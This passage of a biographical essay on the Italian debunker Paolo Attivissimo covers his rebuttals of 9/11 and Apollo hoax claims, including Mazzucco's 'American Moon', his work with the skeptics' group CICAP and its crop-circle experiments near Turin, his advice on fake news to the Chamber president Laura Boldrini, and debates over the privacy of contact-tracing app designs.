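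The group also wrote a free book, *Zerobubbole Pocket* (2008), in reply to the conspiracy DVD *Zero*. Attivissimo and eight others, including Umberto Eco and James Randi, wrote *11/9 La cospirazione impossibile* (2014), a book from the Italian skeptics' association CICAP. Over time the blog's contributors moved towards interviewing survivors and rescuers and examining what they call the real grey areas of the attacks.

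They also answered claims about World Trade Center 7, a 47-storey building that fell at 5:20 in the afternoon although no aircraft had hit it. Many conspiracy theorists take that as the best sign of explosives. The physicist Steven Jones regarded reported pools of molten metal as the key evidence. In April 2007 Undicisettembre (2007) published Attivissimo's translation of an Italian blogger's article on newly available photographs and video of the building's south face. The images showed serious damage, which weakened the claim that the building was undamaged before it collapsed.

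The blog's later *FAQ* on the building refers readers to the final report of NIST, the US standards institute. NIST concluded in 2008 that falling debris mattered mainly because it started fires, and that the fires brought the building down. The photographs were good evidence against the claim that the building was "untouched", but the damage they showed was not the main cause of the collapse. Undicisettembre's writers object to calling the NIST report the "official version" because the phrase suggests that people must accept it without evidence.

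Attivissimo and Salvaggio answer the claim that the Twin Towers fell perfectly vertically, as in a planned demolition, by pointing out that debris landed up to 170 metres away. The falling mass pushed outwards, and the towers opened "like a flower". This refutes the claim of a perfectly vertical fall, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks explosives threw the debris out. Blanchard's and Clifton's evidence is more useful against that view.

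### Massimo Mazzucco and "American Moon"

Attivissimo's most persistent opponent on both subjects is Massimo Mazzucco, an Italian photographer and film director who edits the website luogocomune.net. He has made long films on 9/11 and a three-and-a-half-hour film on Apollo, *American Moon*. Brain_use (2013), in *Réponses aux questions de Massimo Mazzucco di Jérôme Quirant*, accuses Mazzucco of "challenging" well-known debunkers to promote his films. Brain_use is on the opposing side of the dispute, and Mazzucco's challenges may deserve answers whatever his motive.

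The Italian magazine MOW introduces an interview with Mazzucco by giving the supposed motive for a hoax, which is that the United States could not reach the Moon as planned and had to save its credibility. *Massimo Mazzucco's American Moon*, an admiring review (Garcia, 2019), lists the film's claims that the flag moves when it shouldn't, that the footprints are too sharp for dry dust and must have needed moisture, and that the radio delay in one Apollo 15 exchange is too short. In the film, well-known photographers look at the Apollo pictures and say that nobody could have taken them on the Moon. Garcia also says that Mazzucco demolishes the arguments of "the Italian NASA spokesperson Paolo Attivissimo", but Attivissimo has never been a NASA spokesperson.

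When *Il Giornale* asked in an article why the Apollo photographs show no stars, Attivissimo answered that a camera set for the sunlit ground can't record anything so faint, Blitz Quotidiano reports. Mazzucco gives the same explanation in his film, and Garcia praises the film for rejecting a bad argument.

The Apollo 15 delay is the most precise of the objections. Mazzucco found it on DVDs from the publisher Spacecraft Films, and says that the clip in the Apollo Lunar Surface Journal has a longer, "corrected" pause. Attivissimo later added a reply about these DVDs to his section on the radio delay. If the copies differ, somebody changed one of them, but the difference doesn't show which one. The DVDs' makers may have trimmed a pause, or the pause may belong to a remark that wasn't a reply at all. Comparing both copies with the original mission tape would settle it. Even a real fault in this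 exchange would not explain the echoes that Girlanda's students measured on other missions.

Oliviero Toscani and Peter Lindbergh are among the photographers who claim that the Apollo photos are fake. Attivissimo doesn't dispute their talent, but in *How come famous photographers claim that the Apollo photos are fake?* he argues that all their experience comes from Earth. They say that radiation should have fogged the film, as airport X-ray machines do. He replies that radiation in space is far weaker than an X-ray scanner's, and that film survived on uncrewed American and Soviet probes. The comparison with the probes is good, but it would be better with figures for the radiation doses and each film's sensitivity.

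The photographers also say that extreme heat or cold would have jammed the cameras. Attivissimo answers that the Moon has no air to heat or chill a camera by contact. He is right that a freezing day on Earth is a poor guide, but a camera in a vacuum still warms in sunlight and cools in shade, so his answer is incomplete without details of how NASA protected the film.

Attivissimo again points to bumps and hollows in the ground to explain why some shadows aren't parallel. Perspective is a simpler explanation. An expert quoted by Royal Museums Greenwich says that it makes parallel lines seem to converge in a flat picture, and that anyone can see the effect outdoors when the Sun is low.

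The photographers' other main complaint is that the ground in some pictures is bright in the middle and dark towards the edges, as if lit by a spotlight that was too small. Attivissimo replies that lunar soil reflects light unevenly and that Chinese probes have photographed the same glow. He also compared the picture they were judging, the portrait of Buzz Aldrin numbered AS11-40-5903, with the unprocessed scan. The version in *American Moon* has much stronger contrast than the scan, where the differences in brightness are small. Anyone can repeat this comparison, which makes it a stronger argument than his remarks about the photographers' lack of experience.

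Attivissimo found a more serious problem with another picture that Mazzucco showed to Toscani, Lindbergh, Toni Thorimbert and Aldo Fallai. It was a montage that Ed Hengeveld had made in 2008, adding a digital Sun with lens flare that no 1960s camera could produce. The four called it a fake because its lighting was inconsistent. Their verdict is therefore no evidence against Apollo, although it does suggest that they can recognise a composite. A fair test would give them unprocessed Apollo scans mixed with montages and studio shots, all unlabelled.

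## Work with skeptic groups and public bodies

CICAP, which produced the 2014 book on 9/11 to which Attivissimo contributed, is an association of Italian skeptics, who want evidence for paranormal or pseudoscientific claims before believing them. The science journalist Piero Angela founded it in January 1989 with a group of scientists including three Nobel Prize winners, according to CICAP's short history in English. Marzaro (2020) begins the history earlier, with the arrival of parapsychology on Italian television, the American investigator James Randi and a critical inquiry into the subject in 1978. The last letter of the name originally stood for "paranormal" but now stands for "pseudosciences", a much broader category.

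CICAP had 1,814 members and 18 local groups at the end of 2021, according to its yearly report, *Resoconto annuale 2021*. Volunteers do the association's work. An investigations group answers people who send in odd photographs, reports of supposed ghosts and UFOs, or questions about dubious theories. It dealt with 52 requests in 2021, far fewer than in earlier years. The *Resoconto* suggests, hopefully, that people may have become more critical, but they may also be taking their questions elsewhere.

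CICAP also trains investigators. Its 2021 course had 30 participants, the maximum, and consisted of 27 online lessons and several workshops, including a night looking for ghosts in a castle at Padernello. The teachers include physicists, psychologists and conjurors. Conjurors are useful because scientists used to instruments may not think to look for a trick.

### Testing a claim about wheat

CICAP's work on crop circles, patterns of flattened plants that appear overnight in fields, is an example of such checking. Francesco Grassi, an electronic engineer, coordinates the association's study team, according to CICAP's *Special Crop Circles*. The team examined a claim by Eltjo Haselhoff, who had measured the nodes, or joints, on wheat stems. He found that node length varied with distance from the centre of a circle, and took this as a sign that a ball of light had formed the circle.

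Grassi accepted the equation but rejected the conclusion, because stems measured in a circle made by people could show the same correlation. The measurement therefore can't distinguish human-made circles from any other kind. The claim lacked a control, meaning the same measurements on circles whose makers are known. The team's web section also lists Haselhoff's reply and a letter in which the journal *Physiologia Plantarum* rejected the team's own paper.

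Some crop shapes form without human makers. When a news site reported mysterious shapes in a field at Cassano d'Adda, near Milan, in May 2012, Grassi (2012) replied in *Cerchi nel grano* that bad weather had flattened the crop. Plants at the edge of a patch flattened by weather are only partly bent over, whereas a circle made by people has a clean border. Grassi also corrected the website of the magazine *Focus*, which had attributed the shapes to people.

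Grassi spent years on a claim by CICAP's critics that the association had blamed crop circles on hedgehogs running round and round. He had already argued with Massimo Mazzucco about it in 2009. The source was *Flying Saucer Review*, a UFO magazine that published an article on hedgehogs in October 1983, more than five years before CICAP existed.

### President in Ticino, guest in Padua

Attivissimo was president of CICAP Ticino, the group for Italian-speaking Switzerland, until April 2016, according to his CV. *Luna, complottismo e informazione* confirms that he is a former president. He doesn't give the year he joined or took office, and the February 2024 version of the CV lists no current position in either association. The post was probably small, since the Ticino group held two meetings with its members in 2021, some years after he left it, in October and December.

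Since then he has spoken at CICAP events. In April 2021 he gave an online talk on what will become of digital memories, in a series that CICAP had started during the pandemic. It was the most watched talk of the series that year, with 3,070 views by the time of the annual report. That is few compared with his several hundred thousand followers, but CICAP's most popular video of 2021 had only 5,471 views.

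The association's festival in Padua has featured him more often. The programme of CICAP Fest (2022) lists him in four sessions over three days in June. He opened the first morning with a talk on computer security and everyday privacy, then moderated a discussion of Moon elevators and laser weapons, introduced a session on steampunk and "mad" scientists, and joined a panel on time travel. Only the first is close to his usual work, which suggests that the organisers also valued him as a science-fiction enthusiast who can keep a conversation going.

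In November 2025 he was in the cast of an evening variety show about space, with several physicists and a musician from the comic group Banda Osiris. *Sconfinare* (2025), the press release for that year's CICAP Fest, describes him as a journalist and computer specialist and gives him no CICAP title. CICAP's president at the time was Lorenzo Montali, a social psychologist.

### The crop circle near Turin

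Attivissimo mentions under "trivia" in his CV that he helped make a crop circle near Turin in 2014. Grassi organised it and claimed the work for himself and six others. The Daily Grail's *Cold Fusion in an Italian Crop Circle* lists them as Attivissimo, Marco Morocutti, Simone Angioni, Antonio Ghidoni, Davide Dal Pos and Alessandra Pandolfi. Although Grassi is a full member of CICAP, he presented the circle as his team's work, not the association's.

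The formation, which measured 65 by 120 metres, appeared in a wheat field at Marocchi, near the village of Poirino, on the morning of Saturday 21 June. Grassi called it the "LENR Clock", after "low energy nuclear reactions", another name for cold fusion, the disputed idea that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature. Laughing Squid reported that the team made it in a single night with the field owner's permission. Grassi's announcement didn't describe the tools, but circle makers commonly press the crop down with boards. He has pointed out the marks of such boards in photographs of a 2008 formation in England. His 530-page book on the subject includes exercises for beginners.

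Grassi explained the purpose of the 2014 crop circle on Facebook, in a statement quoted in TheBlaze's *What (or Who) Created This Crop Circle Overnight in Italy* (2014). The first simple circles, Grassi said, appeared around 1980 and were less than ten metres across, and people claimed that humans couldn't have made them. Now seven people had made something far bigger in a few hours. Grassi left readers to continue the reasoning themselves. The rectangle around the 2014 design has roughly a hundred times the area of a ten-metre circle.

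A single human-made crop circle as large and complex as those attributed to aliens is enough to defeat the argument that people couldn't have made them. It doesn't establish who made any other circle, and a believer can always answer that people made only some of them.

That is more or less what happened. Facebook commenters credited extraterrestrials anyway, and others began decoding the pattern on Crop Circle Connector, a website for enthusiasts. One contributor there noticed that one of the large disks had what looked like clock hands but was divided into eight units, and wondered whether it was tied to the eight-year cycle of Venus. Grassi had already called it a clock, but the rest of the interpretation was the contributor's own.

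Horace Drew, a more careful believer who writes as "Red Collie", accepted the confession and called the 2014 circle a fake in Crop Circle Connector's *Aeroporto Torino Aeritalia, Turin, Piedmont, Italy. Reported 23rd June* (2015). Drew's reasons were that the circle was messy on the ground, that it had no coherent binary code, and that somebody had paid the farmer beforehand. Drew thought the fakers had imitated two earlier formations in the area that seemed authentic, one from 2013 and one from 2011 near Poirino.

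But Grassi had made the 2011 circle too, with six other people. He revealed this in October 2012 at CICAP's convention in Volterra, and described the circle as a successful "social experiment". He published the drawings and the stages of construction in his book. Before his announcement, believers had had more than a year to study the formation. They had found letters in it, in the eight-digit binary code that computers use for text, which spelled "Ea Enki space". Ea and Enki are two names of one Mesopotamian god, and a contributor to the 2015 page suggested that the message might mean the god was in space.

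The 2011 circle is therefore a much better experiment than the 2014 one. In 2014 the makers announced themselves at once, so nobody had the chance to be wrong about the circle's origin. In 2011 they kept quiet at first, and an experienced judge of crop circles considered their work authentic, even nearly three years after they confessed. Drew's signs of authenticity, a tidy field and a clever code, evidently indicate skilled work. One circle is not enough to show how often believers are wrong. Attivissimo is named only in connection with the 2014 team.

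Drew's 2015 article described a new formation near Turin's airport, whose binary message he read as "timeo ET ferentes!" He took it as a warning about extraterrestrials bearing gifts, adapted from Virgil's line about the Greeks and the wooden horse. Other contributors objected that *et* is Latin for "and" or "even". One thought that whoever made the 2011 circle had also made this one, which would point to Grassi's group, but nobody had claimed it when Drew wrote.

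Experiments like the one in 2011 are open to an ethical objection because they create a false mystery before resolving it, which is a particular concern for a hoax-checker. The crop circle Attivissimo helped with mostly avoided this problem because the field's owner had agreed and the makers told the public within days. These precautions made it somewhat less useful as a test.

### Advising the President of the Chamber

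Attivissimo's most political work was for the President of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Italy's parliament. He says in his CV that he was the President's consultant on "fake news" in 2016 and 2017, but he doesn't describe the advice or mention a fee.

The President in those years was Laura Boldrini, a left-wing politician who was herself a frequent target of hoaxes. In February 2017 she launched *Basta bufale* ("Enough hoaxes"), a public appeal asking schools, the press, businesses and social networks to help counter false stories. That autumn she and the education minister, Valeria Fedeli, presented a programme to teach secondary-school pupils how to recognise them. It is unclear how much of this came from Attivissimo, but the programme fits his earlier work, which included exercises with students on tracing news photographs to their source.

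Many people dislike politicians sponsoring fact-checking, and they have a point. Politicians gain when the public learns to distrust hostile stories, some of which are true. Boldrini's experience as a victim gave her good reason to care about the problem, but also a personal interest in how people defined it. Even an honest adviser could lend credibility to a campaign that later targeted inconvenient reporting.

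Much depends on what the politician is sponsoring. Boldrini's appeal had no legal force, so newspapers and social networks could ignore it. Pupils, however, have to attend lessons in school. If they learn how to find the original of a photograph, they can use the skill to check any politician's claims, including the sponsor's. A list of approved news outlets would be much harder to defend.

Attivissimo's work as an adviser raises a separate problem, because he was also checking political hoaxes on his blog at the time, and a check on a story about Boldrini would have involved someone he was advising. The remedy is to tell readers about the connection and show them the evidence, as he did when he recommended a friend's film. His usual practice of linking to sources helps, since readers who distrust him can read the sources themselves.

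Work with public bodies also raises the question of who chooses the experts. At its 2025 festival, CICAP gave its prize "in defence of reason" to Francesca Russo, a public-health official in the Veneto region who had declined to take part in Italy's national advisory group on vaccination. The organisers said her decision had encouraged public debate about the scientific criteria for appointing experts to such bodies. An adviser on hoaxes does not have power comparable to that of the group's members, but a politician who picks one also decides whose judgement the public will hear.

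### Contact tracing and privacy

In 2020 the European Science-Media Hub (ESMH), a European Parliament service that helps journalists and the public with scientific subjects, interviewed Attivissimo about the "new tech normalcy" of the pandemic. Governments were starting to lift their lockdowns and hoped phone apps could warn people who had been near someone infected. *Scientist*, ESMH's profile of him, says he had followed "from the early stages" the dispute inside PEPP-PT, a European consortium developing the technology for such apps.

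The dispute was about where to keep the information. In both main designs, phones use Bluetooth to send out random codes that change every few minutes, and each phone stores the codes it picks up from nearby phones. In a centralised system, the phone of someone who tests positive uploads the codes it has *received*. A server run by the health authority works out whose they are and sends the warnings. In a decentralised system, the infected person's phone uploads the codes it has *sent*. Every other phone downloads that list and checks it against the codes it has stored, so the server never receives a record of who met whom.

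The centralised design lets epidemiologists see how contacts cluster, but it also creates a record that a government could later use to map people's friendships or find out who attended a meeting. Decentralised systems avoid that record but aren't perfectly private, because somebody who met only one person on a given day will know who was infected if a warning comes for that day. Several research institutions, including Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, left PEPP-PT in April 2020 over its direction, and both the Swiss and the Italian apps eventually used the decentralised design.

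Attivissimo's refusal to give WhatsApp access to his phone contacts suggests that he would be wary of the central server. This is only weak evidence, because a health authority in an epidemic has a better reason to ask for data than an advertising company does.

ESMH also published an article on whether such an app would be effective and whether it might compromise privacy. The questions are connected because an app that people don't trust won't have many users, and it needs many because it can register an encounter only if both people are running it. If 40% of the population has the app and people mix at random, it can register at most 16% of encounters (0.4 × 0.4). With 80%, it could register up to 64%.

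The interview appeared in a series called "A scientist's opinion". That title only loosely fits a journalist and translator, but ESMH's description of him is accurate, and the public needed someone to explain the argument at least as much as it needed another cryptographer to join it. According to his CV, he has also worked unpaid for several Swiss organisations to protect the digital identities of women who were victims of violence.
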